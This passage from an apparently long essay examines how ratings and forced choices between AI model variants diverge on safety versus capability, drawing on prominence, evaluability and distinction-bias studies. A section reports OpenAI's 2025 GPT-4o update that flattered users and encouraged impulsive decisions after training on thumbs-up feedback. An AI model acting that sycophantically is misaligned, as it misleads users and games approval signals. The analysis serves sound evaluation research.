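If reversals go mostly in one direction and noise doesn't explain them, the task is probably changing how evaluators weigh the options. The best-known example is the prominence effect, in which people give extra weight to the attribute they consider more important when they choose. An evaluator who considers safety more important could therefore rate variant A higher and still choose the safer variant B. Psychologists established the effect with baseball players, road safety programmes and medical treatments. Applying it to AI models is an inference, and the expected direction of the reversals depends on whether evaluators consider safety or capability more important.

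### Choosing between options of equal value

Many theories of choice imply that people who value two options equally will pick between them at random. Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, tested this by having people make the options equal themselves. In one of his experiments, 101 students saw ten pairs of options, with one figure missing from each pair. One pair was two gift packages, the first with $10 in cash and a coupon book worth $32, the second with $20 in cash and a coupon book worth $18. Each student saw three of these four amounts and filled in the fourth so that the packages were equally good. Later in the same session, the students chose between the packages they had equated.

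Across the ten pairs, the students chose the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important 78% of the time. They had rated importance a week after choosing, by dividing 100 points between the two attributes. The figure was highest for the gift packages, at 88%, where the more important attribute received 73 points on average. It was lowest for athletes described by their chin-ups and sit-ups, at 64%, where the average was only 58 points. When the students chose again after a week, 80% of their answers were the same as before, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

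The students may have filled in the wrong numbers. If they asked for too little or too much cash to offset the second package's smaller coupon book, the packages were never equal, and a consistent choice between them would be unsurprising. In one attempt to avoid this problem, Slovic had 14 smokers make a series of accept-or-reject decisions to map out which combinations of cigarettes and money they valued equally. He excluded five because their results depended too heavily on the starting combination. When the remaining nine chose between combinations they had valued equally, five clearly favoured the one with more money, one clearly favoured the one with more cigarettes, and three showed no significant preference.

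His other solution was to drop the numbers. He asked 11 staff at a research institute to imagine two typists, one faster and the other producing better-looking work, and told them that the two advantages cancelled out exactly. Ten chose the typist with the better-looking work. One explained that "others viewing it will see the quality but will not know the speed". A badly chosen number can't explain this result, but the sample was tiny, and people don't always accept an instruction to treat two things as equal. In a follow-up interview, one participant kept crediting the neater typist with extra virtues, such as intelligence and imagination, and the interviewer had to keep making the two typists equal again.

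### Road deaths and costs

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic also showed that the effect is strong enough to matter when the options are not equal. One problem in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* involved two programmes to reduce road casualties in Israel. Programme X would cut yearly casualties to 500 for $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked X. When others filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good, only 4% of their answers implied that X was better.

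Programme X prevents 70 more casualties than Programme Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per casualty prevented. Most people who answered by matching implied that this was too much to pay, while most people who chose between the programmes were willing to pay it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 63% of people would have favoured different programmes under the two procedures. People would also find Programme X easier to defend, because it saves more lives.

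### A weight that depends on the task

The paper's explanation is that people combine the same attributes in both tasks but change how much each one counts. For two attributes, the simplest version of this contingent-weighting model gives an option the value

V = w × safety + (1 − w) × capability,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the task. Under procedure invariance, w would be the same whether people rated, matched or chose. The prominence effect means that w is higher in choice if safety is the prominent attribute, and lower in choice if capability is.

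Variant B leads by 4 points on safety (98% against 94%) and A by 8 points on capability (78% against 70%). B has the higher value when 4w is greater than 8(1 − w), which means when w exceeds 2/3. Suppose an evaluator gives safety a weight of 0.6 when rating and 0.75 when choosing:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating, w = 0.6** | 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 78 = 87.6 | 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 70 = 86.8 | A |
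| **Choosing, w = 0.75** | 0.75 × 94 + 0.25 × 78 = 90.0 | 0.75 × 98 + 0.25 × 70 = 91.0 | B |

The evaluator rates A higher but chooses B, although neither the figures nor the evaluator's opinion of any single figure has changed. The differences in value are only about one point in 100. An evaluator who rounded these values to a 10-point scale would give both variants a 9, and the result would be a tie mismatch instead of a reversal.

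Matching lets a researcher calculate the weight directly. Suppose an evaluator says that B would have to refuse s% of harmful requests to be as good as A. Setting the two values equal gives

w = 8 / (8 + s − 94).

An answer of 99% implies a weight of about 0.62, and 97% implies about 0.73. The method fails for anyone whose weight is below 0.57, because B would have to refuse more than 100% of harmful requests to make up for its weaker coding. Leaving the coding score blank instead avoids this. An evaluator with a weight of 0.5, for example, would say B needs to solve 74% of the coding problems.

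### Which pairs of variants can reverse

Let C be the more capable variant's lead on capability and S the safer variant's lead on safety. The safer variant wins when w, the weight on safety, is greater than C / (C + S), so a reversal occurs only when this threshold lies between the weights used in rating and in choice. For weights of 0.6 and 0.75, the capability lead must be between 1.5 and 3 times the safety lead. The table below keeps B fixed and varies A.

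| Variant A | A's lead on capability | B's lead on safety | Threshold for w | Rating favours | Choice favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 74%, refuses 94% | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | B | B |
| Solves 78%, refuses 94% | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | A | B |
| Solves 84%, refuses 94% | 14 | 4 | 0.78 | A | A |
| Solves 78%, refuses 99% | 8 | −1 | None | A | A |

In the last row, A is better on both attributes, so no weight can make B win. If evaluators often reverse on pairs like this, the cause is noisy answers or a misunderstood task, not changing weights. Under the weighting model, an evaluator who gives safety more weight when choosing than when rating can rate A higher and then choose the safer B, but not the reverse.

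The values of the weights depend on the units. One percentage point on a coding test is not equivalent to one percentage point of refusals, so a weight above 0.5 does not show that the evaluator considers safety more important. The formula also treats every point on a measure alike, although an evaluator might care more about going from 98% to 99% than from 94% to 95%. These simplifications affect which pairs reverse, but a reversal still requires the losing model to be close enough for a modest change in weight to make it win.

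### Health risks and rescue projects

More recent experiments set safety against cost or benefit, so they are closer to the choice between A and B. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) repeated Slovic's design with 1,217 Swedish adults and 131 international experts on health-care priorities. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients needed treatment. The first treatment cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1% of them. The second killed nobody, and participants filled in the price that would make it equally attractive. Later in the survey, they chose between the two treatments, with the second at the price they had given.

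A participant who wrote 1.2 million kronor, for instance, was valuing the prevention of about ten deaths at 200 million kronor, or 20 million each. Someone indifferent at that price should be as willing to reject the safer treatment as to accept it. But members of the public chose the safer treatment 90% of the time, and 94% of the time in a second scenario, where the risk was paralysis. Experts chose it 81% and 86% of the time. Across both scenarios, the rates were 92% for the public and 84% for the experts, so professional experience appears to have reduced the effect only slightly.

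In the cancer scenario, Persson and colleagues kept the answers of only 660 of the 1,217 Swedes, because the others had named a price for the safer treatment that was no higher than the price of the riskier one. The exclusion makes sense, since the safer treatment has no disadvantage at such a price and choosing it proves nothing. But the 90% therefore describes only people who were willing to put a price on the risk. The researchers suspect that most of the others were protesting against the question.

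The safer treatment also removed the risk completely, which people may find especially attractive. The researchers suggest that the effect could be weaker if the risks were 1% and 2%. Choosing B over A would reduce failures to refuse harmful requests from 6% to 2%, not eliminate them.

The 92% measures how common the shift is, not how far the weight changed. When someone has just made two options equal, even a slight increase in the weight of safety is enough to decide the choice. Two real model variants are rarely so evenly balanced, so a small shift would change fewer decisions between them.

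In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) asked participants in Sweden and the United States to compare pairs of medical projects. In one pair, only one project carried a small risk of a deadly side effect. Most people required the riskier project to help more patients before they would call the two equal. When these people later chose between the projects they had equated, 59% in each country picked the one without the risk, even though it would help fewer patients. The American result, from 243 people, was statistically significant, but the Swedish one, from 99, was not.

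That effect is much weaker than the one in the cancer scenario. One plausible reason is that people had to give up different things. Money is easy to dismiss when lives are at stake, but a person who avoids the side effect must leave other patients untreated. Giving up capability could resemble either choice. If B's weaker coding only slows software development, evaluators may dismiss the loss as they would dismiss money. If the model helps doctors find treatments, less capability also means worse health, and safety may have less of an advantage.

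The effect didn't appear everywhere. In another pair, one project treated patients who would certainly die without help, and the other treated patients who had a 30% chance of surviving without it. In Sweden, 79% chose the project for the patients facing certain death, but only 46% did in the United States. The Swedish students had waited at least a month between matching and choosing, while the American participants went straight from one task to the other. The researchers suggest the delay as one possible reason for the difference, though the samples also differed in other ways.

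### From matching to ratings

All of these experiments compare choice with matching, but a reversal involves ratings. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) used several kinds of question, including ratings, to measure people's preferences between options with two attributes, such as price and quality. People favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option to the other, and least often when they matched options or gave them a value in money. Ratings fell in between.

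So the evidence from matching probably overstates how often ratings and choices will disagree. Suppose the weight on safety is 0.5 in matching, 0.6 in rating and 0.75 in choice. Matching and choice then disagree when A's capability lead is between 1 and 3 times B's safety lead, but rating and choice disagree only when it is between 1.5 and 3 times. Asking people how much better one variant is, instead of forcing a choice, would probably not reduce the disagreement with ratings, because Fischer and Hawkins found that such judgements follow the same pattern as choices.

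*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) compared ratings with choices more directly, in ten studies with 9,187 participants. People rated the attractiveness of medical projects seen singly or side by side, or chose which project to carry out. They showed a preference for helping women over men only when they had to choose. This supports the idea that a forced choice can bring out a preference that ratings don't show, even when people rate the options side by side.

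In Nowlis and Simonson's experiment with microwave ovens, choosing favoured the cheaper, lower-quality oven. If quality mattered most to the participants, the prominence effect should have pushed their choices the other way. Either price mattered most to them, or choosing gives more weight to whichever attribute is easiest to compare side by side, which is usually price. Variants described by percentages are easy to compare on both attributes, so the second explanation gives less reason to expect a reversal between A and B.

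### Why the weight might change

Slovic's explanation is that people look for a choice they can justify to themselves and others. "It is better on the thing that matters most" is a simple reason, and easier to state than an exact trade-off. Filling in a number doesn't require such a reason. Erlandsson and colleagues give a similar account of how people chose between projects for men and for women. Saying that men and women matter equally is the easiest position to defend, but people can't give that answer in a forced choice, so they may fall back on the next most defensible one. In the matching task, 88% of the Swedish participants and 95% of the Americans valued both equally. More than 80% of these people then chose to help 100 women over 100 men, although the researchers had encouraged them to choose at random if they had no preference.

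The weakness of this explanation is that people may come up with reasons for a choice after making it. Slovic didn't warn participants in his typist experiment that they would have to explain their choices, so they weren't preparing to defend them to the researcher. They may have wanted to justify their choices to themselves, but that is difficult to observe.

The distortion may instead lie in matching. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, argue that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same form as the answer. That would explain why the prices people put on gambles depend mainly on the amounts of money at stake. Similarly, a person who fills in the price of a treatment may give price too much weight, and their later choice could be closer to what they value. People may also start from the figure next to the blank and adjust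 it too little. Both mechanisms would make the safer treatment look like a bargain when the person returns to choose.

One of Erlandsson and colleagues' pairs, which they left out of the choice analysis, provides some support for this explanation. One project served a group of 200 patients and the other a group of 1,000. Most Swedish participants favoured the smaller group when they filled in how many patients each project should treat, but most favoured the larger group when they filled in the chance of survival. However, Slovic varied which figure was missing and still found that 78% of choices went to the option with the better prominent attribute. The explanation also does little to account for ratings, since a score out of 10 is no closer in form to a coding result than to a refusal rate.

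Fischer and Hawkins prefer the explanation that people reason in the way the question calls for. A choice is a qualitative question, so people answer it with a qualitative comparison, such as which option is better on the main attribute. When asked for an amount, they weigh amounts. This fits the order Fischer and Hawkins found, with ratings in the middle. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* offers the related hypothesis that the prominent attribute counts for more when people aim to tell options apart than when they aim to make them equal. The two accounts are hard to separate because choosing is qualitative and also tells options apart.

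Finally, people may use a lexicographic rule instead of weighing the attributes. They would compare the options on the most important attribute and look at the next one only if the options tied. An evaluator who put safety first would then choose B, however much better A was at coding. In a milder version, people use the most important attribute only to choose between options that seem about equal overall. Slovic acknowledged that his experiments couldn't show whether the effect goes beyond such ties. The road safety problem suggests that it does, because the matching answers overwhelmingly favoured Y. But a third of the people who chose also picked Y, so a strict rule of putting casualties first can't describe everyone.

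Experiments with A and B could distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People seek a choice they can justify | Tell some evaluators that they will have to defend their choice to a safety board, and others to a sales team | Choices move towards the attribute that each audience cares about |
| An attribute weighs more when it has the same form as the answer | In matching, leave the refusal rate blank for some evaluators and the coding score for others | Safety has a higher weight when the refusal rate is blank |
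| Qualitative questions prompt qualitative reasoning | Ask for a choice with reasons in words, and for a choice after evaluators have calculated a total score | The prominent attribute counts for less after the calculation |
| Telling options apart favours the prominent attribute | Forbid some raters from giving two variants the same score | Their ratings move closer to choices |
| People compare only the most important attribute | Keep B's safety lead at 4 points and raise A's coding lead in steps | Evaluators who put safety first choose B at every step |

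More than one explanation could be right. A release committee might weigh the figures carefully in most cases and look for an easily defended reason only when the variants are close. If the need for justification causes the shift, who will see the decision matters as much as the wording of the question. If matching causes it, ratings and choices may agree better than the classic experiments suggest. Neither explanation settles whether the rating or the choice is the better guide.

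### Is safety or capability the prominent attribute?

Evaluators may see safety as the more important attribute, partly because it resembles the health risks in these experiments. A committee that releases A must explain why it accepted three times as many failures to refuse harmful requests. If someone then uses A to cause harm, the committee will find it hard to justify its decision by citing 8 extra points on a coding test. Choosing B is easier to defend, because few people will criticise a committee for being careful. On this view, evaluators give safety more weight when they choose than when they rate, so those who reverse their preference favour A in the ratings and B in the choices.

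But evaluators may well treat capability as a model's main purpose and safety as a requirement that both variants already meet. Someone choosing a coding assistant can say "it solves more problems" and expect colleagues to agree. Benchmark scores are also what outsiders notice, as the blog paddo did with those of Anthropic's two configurations. If capability is prominent, the weights in the earlier example could be swapped, with safety weighted 0.75 in rating and 0.6 in choice. The evaluator would then rate B higher, by 91.0 to 90.0, but choose A, by 87.6 to 86.8.

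Which attribute seems most important may also depend on who is judging. Given the same pair of models, a safety team might rate the more capable one higher but choose the safer one, while a group of programmers might do the opposite. If a study combined the two groups, researchers might find equal numbers of reversals in each direction and conclude that there was no prominence effect. The stated purpose of the model probably matters too, since a refusal rate means something different for a public chatbot than for a tool that only trusted staff can use. The layout of the figures could also affect which one stands out.

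Slovic's method could test this empirically. Each evaluator would fill in the coding score that makes B as good as A, then choose between the equated variants a week later. On a separate day, the evaluator would divide 100 points between safety and capability for a stated purpose. If one of these attributes is prominent, most choices should go to the variant that is better on it. Grouping evaluators by how they divided their points would keep opposite reversals from cancelling out.

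To measure the size of the shift, the researcher would need pairs that haven't been equated, with capability leads ranging from about one to four times the safety lead. As that ratio rises, ratings and choices should both switch from the safer variant to the more capable one, but at different points. A switch at a ratio of r implies a weight on safety of r / (1 + r). If an evaluator's ratings switch at 1.5 and their choices switch at 3, the weights on safety are 0.6 and 0.75, so safety is the prominent attribute. Capability is the prominent attribute if the choices switch at a lower ratio than the ratings.

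## How the display of capability and safety metrics changes the verdict

Evaluators who care a lot about safety may still give it little weight in a rating if they can't tell what the safety figure means. "Refuses 94% of harmful requests" is hard to judge alone, but next to 98% it is clearly the worse result. How a developer displays the figures can therefore change which variant wins, even if evaluators care about safety as much as before. The experiments that support this used dictionaries, ice cream, exam scores and imaginary disasters, so applying their results to AI models is an inference.

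### Figures that are hard to judge alone

According to the evaluability hypothesis, someone who sees only one option has to judge its figures from what they already know. If they know which values are typical, they can tell whether a figure is good, and it affects their rating. If they don't, they tend to treat it as roughly average, so two options that differ only on that attribute get similar ratings. Separate ratings therefore depend mostly on the attributes that are easy to judge. When the options appear together, anyone can see which figure is better, so the attribute that was hard to judge gains weight, and the preference reverses if it gains enough.

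Hsee illustrated it with second-hand music dictionaries. He asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller one offered more. A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. The difference among students who saw only one dictionary was too small to be conclusive by itself, but the shift between seeing both and seeing one was well beyond chance.

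Hsee and colleagues later measured how much background information affects ratings. They asked 294 students to imagine working in a university admissions office and to rate one applicant's potential from 0 to 10. The applicant had scored 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400 on an unfamiliar exam. Some students knew only that higher scores were better, while others also knew either the average score or the best and worst scores.

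| What students knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only that higher is better** | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| **The average is 1,250** | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| **Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400** | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students with no background information rated the best score only 0.71 points above the worst, a difference that could easily be chance. When students knew the range, the gap was 5.26 points. Students who knew the average mostly sorted scores into good and bad. They gave clearly different ratings to 1,200 and 1,300, which lie on either side of the average, but not to 1,300 and 1,400.

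An evaluator who sees variant A alone, which refuses 94% of harmful requests, may know as little as the students in the top row. If the evaluator learns that similar models average 96%, A looks bad and B, at 98%, looks good. If the average is 90%, both look good, and their safety ratings will barely differ.

Which figure is harder to judge depends on the evaluator. A programmer may know that 78% is a strong result on a particular coding test but not know how many harmful requests a model should refuse. That programmer would tend to rate A higher when the variants appear separately, then give safety more weight when they appear together, which could produce the reversal from A to B. A safety tester who knows refusal rates but not the coding test could switch from B to A. If neither figure means much to the evaluator, the separate ratings will be close, and tie mismatches become more likely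 than reversals.

A yes-or-no attribute is usually easy to judge, because people know both possible answers. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Lowenthal with two imaginary candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but had been convicted of a minor offence, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People voted for the candidate with more jobs but, in separate ratings, favoured the one with the clean record. Because one group chose and the other rated, seeing the candidates together or separately may not explain the whole difference. Still, "passed the safety review" would probably affect a separate rating of an AI model more than "refuses 94%" does.

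### When a worse option looks better

*Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) showed that people who see options separately can even value the worse one more highly. In one experiment, 69 students said what they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor served 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other served 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so the ice cream rose above the rim. In another, 104 students priced sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones.

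| | Average offer, seen separately | Average offer, seen together |
|---|---|---|
| **8 oz of ice cream, underfilled cup** | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| **7 oz of ice cream, overfilled cup** | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| **31 intact pieces and 9 broken** | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| **24 intact pieces** | $32.69 | $29.70 |

People cannot easily say what 8 ounces of ice cream is worth, but they can see whether it fills the cup. They judge the amount against the nearest available reference, even when that reference is irrelevant. In a third experiment, students rated a friend as more generous for giving them a $45 scarf (an average of 5.63 out of 6) than a $55 coat (5.00). The scarf was among the most expensive in a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50, and the coat was among the cheapest in a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500.

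Vonasch and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2023. In all three, the less valuable option was again judged more favourably when each person saw only one option. The results were less consistent when people saw both options side by side, and they showed no significant preference for the larger dinnerware set. The replication therefore supports the effect on separate judgements more strongly than the full reversal.

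Safety reports could have a similar effect. Suppose one variant's report lists 24 safety tests, all passed. Another variant's report lists 40 tests, of which it passed 31, including the same 24. If people each read only one report, they may rate the first variant higher, although nobody knows how it would have done on the other 16 tests. The analogy is imperfect because a failed safety test, unlike a broken saucer, may reveal a real danger. But if people rate variants separately, a developer could gain by reporting fewer tests.

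### Telling evaluability from prominence

Under the prominence effect, the form of the answer changes how much weight an attribute gets. Under the evaluability hypothesis, the weight can stay the same while the presentation changes how much of a difference the evaluator notices. The weighting formula can show this with one addition. Let w be the weight on safety, as before, and let k be the share of B's 4-point safety lead that affects the evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator fully understands A's 8-point lead in coding, B wins when

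w × k × 4 > (1 − w) × 8.

Suppose w is 0.75 throughout. When the evaluator sees the variants side by side, k is 1, so the left side is 3, the right side is 2, and B wins. If the evaluator sees them separately and k falls to 0.5, the left side drops to 1.5 while the right side stays at 2, so A wins. The verdict reverses even though the evaluator cares just as much about safety. A k of 0.5 is not extreme, since in the exam study the gap between the best and worst scores without background information was about a seventh of the gap when students knew the range.

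Hsee tested the explanation by making the same figure harder or easier to judge. In his experiment with 202 students, one CD player held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Among the half who were told nothing else about distortion, those who saw both players offered $228 for the one with better sound and $204 for the one that held more discs. Those who saw only one player offered $212 for the one with better sound and $256 for the one that held more discs. The other half also learned that distortion in most CD players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for the player with better sound whether they saw both players ($222 to $186) or only one ($222 to $177).

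Hsee argues that the range did not change which attribute mattered more, so prominence can't explain why the reversal disappeared. That seems right, although the experiment did not completely isolate the effect of presentation. Students who saw both players said which one they would pay more for before naming their prices, so the prices may reflect that choice.

An experiment with A and B could separate the two explanations more clearly. All evaluators would see the range of coding scores among comparable models, but only half would see the range of refusal rates. Each group would score the variants separately, score them together and choose between them. Suppose the evaluators consider safety more important, and a reversal from A to B occurs when nobody sees the range of refusal rates. The explanations then predict different winners:

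| Task | Evaluability, no safety range | Evaluability, safety range shown | Prominence, with or without the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score each variant separately** | A | B | A |
| **Score both variants together** | B | B | A |
| **Choose between them** | B | B | B |

The joint scores alone would not settle the matter. Hsee considers a broader version of the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute gains weight whenever people see options together. On that view, B would also win the joint scoring. But even this version would not predict that showing the safety range changes the separate scores, so comparing those scores with and without the range is more useful. The researcher should also ask participants how important each attribute is, in case seeing the range makes them care more about safety.

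Both effects could operate at once. Nowlis and Simonson also told people the range of microwave-oven prices, but according to Hsee and colleagues, this did not reduce the difference between ratings and choices. Microwave prices were already familiar, so the range may have added little. Still, the result suggests that explaining what a refusal rate means could remove one cause of reversals and leave another in place.

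### How a display can favour one metric

Adding reference values is the best-supported way to change how people judge a figure. A's 94% and B's 98% refusal rates for harmful requests look far apart if the card gives a range of 90% to 99% for comparable models, but similar if the range is 50% to 99%. Both ranges could be accurate, depending on which models the developer considers comparable.

A pass mark has a stronger effect because it reduces each model's refusal rate to a pass or a fail. If the required rate is 95%, A fails and B passes. If it is 90%, both pass, and an evaluator who sees only "passed" has no reason to prefer B on safety.

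The designer of an overall index makes the trade-off before evaluators see the result. If the index is the average of the coding score and the refusal rate, A gets (78 + 94) / 2 = 86 and B gets (70 + 98) / 2 = 84. But suppose the designer first rescales refusal rates so that 90% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 100. A's safety score is now 44 and B's is 89. With unchanged coding scores, the averages are about 61 for A and 79 for B. Both indexes nominally give safety and capability equal weight, but A wins on the first and B wins on the second. Evaluators who see only the index will probably rate and choose consistently because they have just one number to compare, so their consistency doesn't show whether they would accept the trade-off.

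Extra decimals can make chance differences look meaningful. Suppose two variants face 500 harmful requests, and one refuses 471 while the other refuses 473. A card could report these results as 94.2% and 94.6%. The margin of error on each figure is about 2 percentage points, so the results are not good evidence that either variant is safer. Rounding to whole numbers gives 94% and 95%, which also exaggerates the difference. Someone who sees one card is unlikely to care about 0.4 of a point, but someone who must choose may use it to break a tie. Test size matters too. If the figures for A and B came from only 50 requests, the gap between 94% and 98% would be two refusals, 47 versus 49.

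Units, order and position may also change the verdict. The same result could appear as A complying with 6 harmful requests in 100 or with 600 in 10,000, and the larger number may seem more alarming. Evaluators may also anchor on the first figure they read, or assume the one in the largest type is the most important. These predictions are plausible, but Hsee's experiments did not vary the layout. A researcher could test them by giving evaluators the same results on differently arranged cards. Randomising the order of the figures would balance out order effects but would not correct for a misleading reference value or index.

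### Refusals or failures

Reporting failures instead of successes can make B's safety advantage look much larger. A refusal rate of 98% for B against 94% for A sounds like a small lead. But if a model complies with every request it does not refuse, A complies with 6% and B with 2%, so A fails three times as often. The developer could also report the coding results as either successes or failures.

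| What the card reports | B's safety advantage | A's coding advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Successes** | 98% against 94%, or 1.04 times as many refusals | 78% against 70%, or 1.11 times as many solutions |
| **Failures** | 2% against 6%, so A fails 3 times as often | 22% against 30%, so B fails 1.36 times as often |

An evaluator who subtracts finds a 4-point lead for B and an 8-point lead for A in both rows. An evaluator who compares ratios sees a larger advantage for A when the card reports successes and for B when it reports failures. A card that mixes the two formats favours B if it shows "solves 78%" and "complies with 6%", and A if it shows "fails 22%" and "refuses 94%".

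People respond to proportions, even when this leads them to save fewer lives. In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) gave 44 students a series of imaginary emergencies. In one, a limited supply of antibiotics could save either 225 of 300 people exposed to anthrax in one city or 230 of 920 in another. When students saw one programme at a time, they gave higher ratings to those that saved a larger proportion, averaging 0.88 against 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they saw both programmes, 48% of their answers favoured saving the larger proportion, although it meant five more deaths.

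People therefore still thought in proportions when they saw the programmes side by side. Students who said they relied more on analysis than intuition were less likely to favour the larger proportion in these comparisons. In later experiments, most participants agreed on reflection that saving more lives should come first.

Bartels changed the size of the group at risk rather than describing the same result first as a success and then as a failure. An experiment by Jenni and Loewenstein, which he also discusses, comes closer to the case of A and B. People were more willing to support a measure that would prevent two traffic deaths a year when told that these were two of the four deaths at one intersection than when told that they were two of 112 in the region. Similarly, a developer can say that B refuses 4 more harmful requests in every 100, or that it eliminates 4 of every 6 failures. Both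 statements are true, but the second will probably make B look better.

Milwaukee faced a similar comparison after the parasite *Cryptosporidium* contaminated its water supply in 1993. According to Bartels, the city's treatment plants removed about 99% of the parasite, and in 1994 the city allocated $89 million to raise this to 99.999%, among other improvements. The removal rate rose by less than one percentage point, but the share left in the water fell a thousandfold. Bartels cites this as an example of people valuing complete solutions even when the absolute gain is small. But a small increase in a high success rate can prevent a lot of harm when it applies to many cases. If A and B each received a million harmful requests, A would comply with 60,000 and B with 20,000. With only 100 requests, they would comply with 6 and 2. An evaluator can't tell from the percentages alone how many harmful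 requests a model will receive.

### Differences that fade in use

Comparing variants side by side makes differences easier to see, but can make them seem more important than they will be in use. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems. Some considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them on a scale from 1 to 9, while others considered only one figure.

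| Copies sold | Predicted happiness, all figures seen together | Predicted happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| **80** | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| **160** | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| **240** | 8.54 | 7.86 |

People who saw all four sales figures for a book expected to be much happier selling 240 copies than 80. People who saw only one figure were almost equally happy with either. But even they were much happier with 80 sales than with none, because anyone can tell that having no buyers is bad. Hsee and Zhang use the term "distinction bias" for the tendency to exaggerate differences when comparing options side by side. They expect it when two options differ only in degree, but not when one is good and the other bad, or when people can easily judge each value alone. When the researchers replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, students gave nearly the same answers in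 both conditions.

Distinction bias can also lead people to choose something they enjoy less. In another experiment, some students chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of these students, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students received one option without knowing about the alternative. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who wrote about a success rated their experience 2.41 on average, and those who wrote about a failure rated it −0.71. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

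*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, is the one later attempt to repeat the work recorded in *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. It reproduced the pattern for book sales, but the catalogue lists the overall outcome as mixed.

For A and B, distinction bias is most relevant to small differences in capability. A developer comparing two benchmark scores may see a clear winner, while someone who uses only one of the variants doesn't notice the difference. A programmer who gives the model hundreds of similar tasks might notice the 8-point gap between A and B, but someone who gives it ten probably wouldn't, since A would solve an average of 7.8 of them and B would solve 7.

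Safety is different because a model can harm people other than its user. A user who never makes a harmful request cannot notice whether the refusal rate is 94% or 98%, but the difference affects anyone harmed when the model helps someone else. Hsee and Zhang measured happiness, so their results do not show that an unnoticed difference in safety is unimportant.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how favourable metrics conflicted with the impressions of people who had used the model.

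Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective objections. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

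One interpretation is based on evaluability. A positive A/B result is easy to recognise as good news, while "slightly off" has no scale or obvious reference point. The metrics also left out sycophancy, so readers of the results could not weigh it against anything. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

The A/B tests may also have shared a bias with the training. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The tests counted the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to win approval could do well on them. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

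The case shows that a release decision can follow favourable metrics over a warning that turns out to be right, but without a comparison group it does not show that displaying the metrics caused the decision. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have held the update back if the experts' comments had appeared first or if the results had included a sycophancy score. The company may have considered users' reactions better evidence than the doubts of a few testers. The case also does not reveal a reversal between ratings and forced choices, because OpenAI's account does not report the A/B tests' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings separately from the side-by-side preferences.

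## What human evaluators do when they rate and compare model outputs

Two further safety studies collected both ratings and choices from human evaluators. In one, clinicians scored and compared medical answers from 13 language models. In the other, reviewers scored and ranked answers from model variants that OpenAI had trained for safety in different ways. In both studies, evaluators judged individual outputs, and the researchers averaged the results to compare models.

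### Clinicians' scores and choices

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyse 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians used MOOVE, an online platform that shows two answers to a medical question without naming the models behind them. They picked the better answer and also scored answers on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, from −2 (a severe failure) to +2 (a strong answer). The researchers count −1 and −2 as clinically meaningful failures.

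They conclude that clinicians' choices are a poor guide to safety. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier workshop version by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 choices. The paper's own figures only partly support this conclusion.

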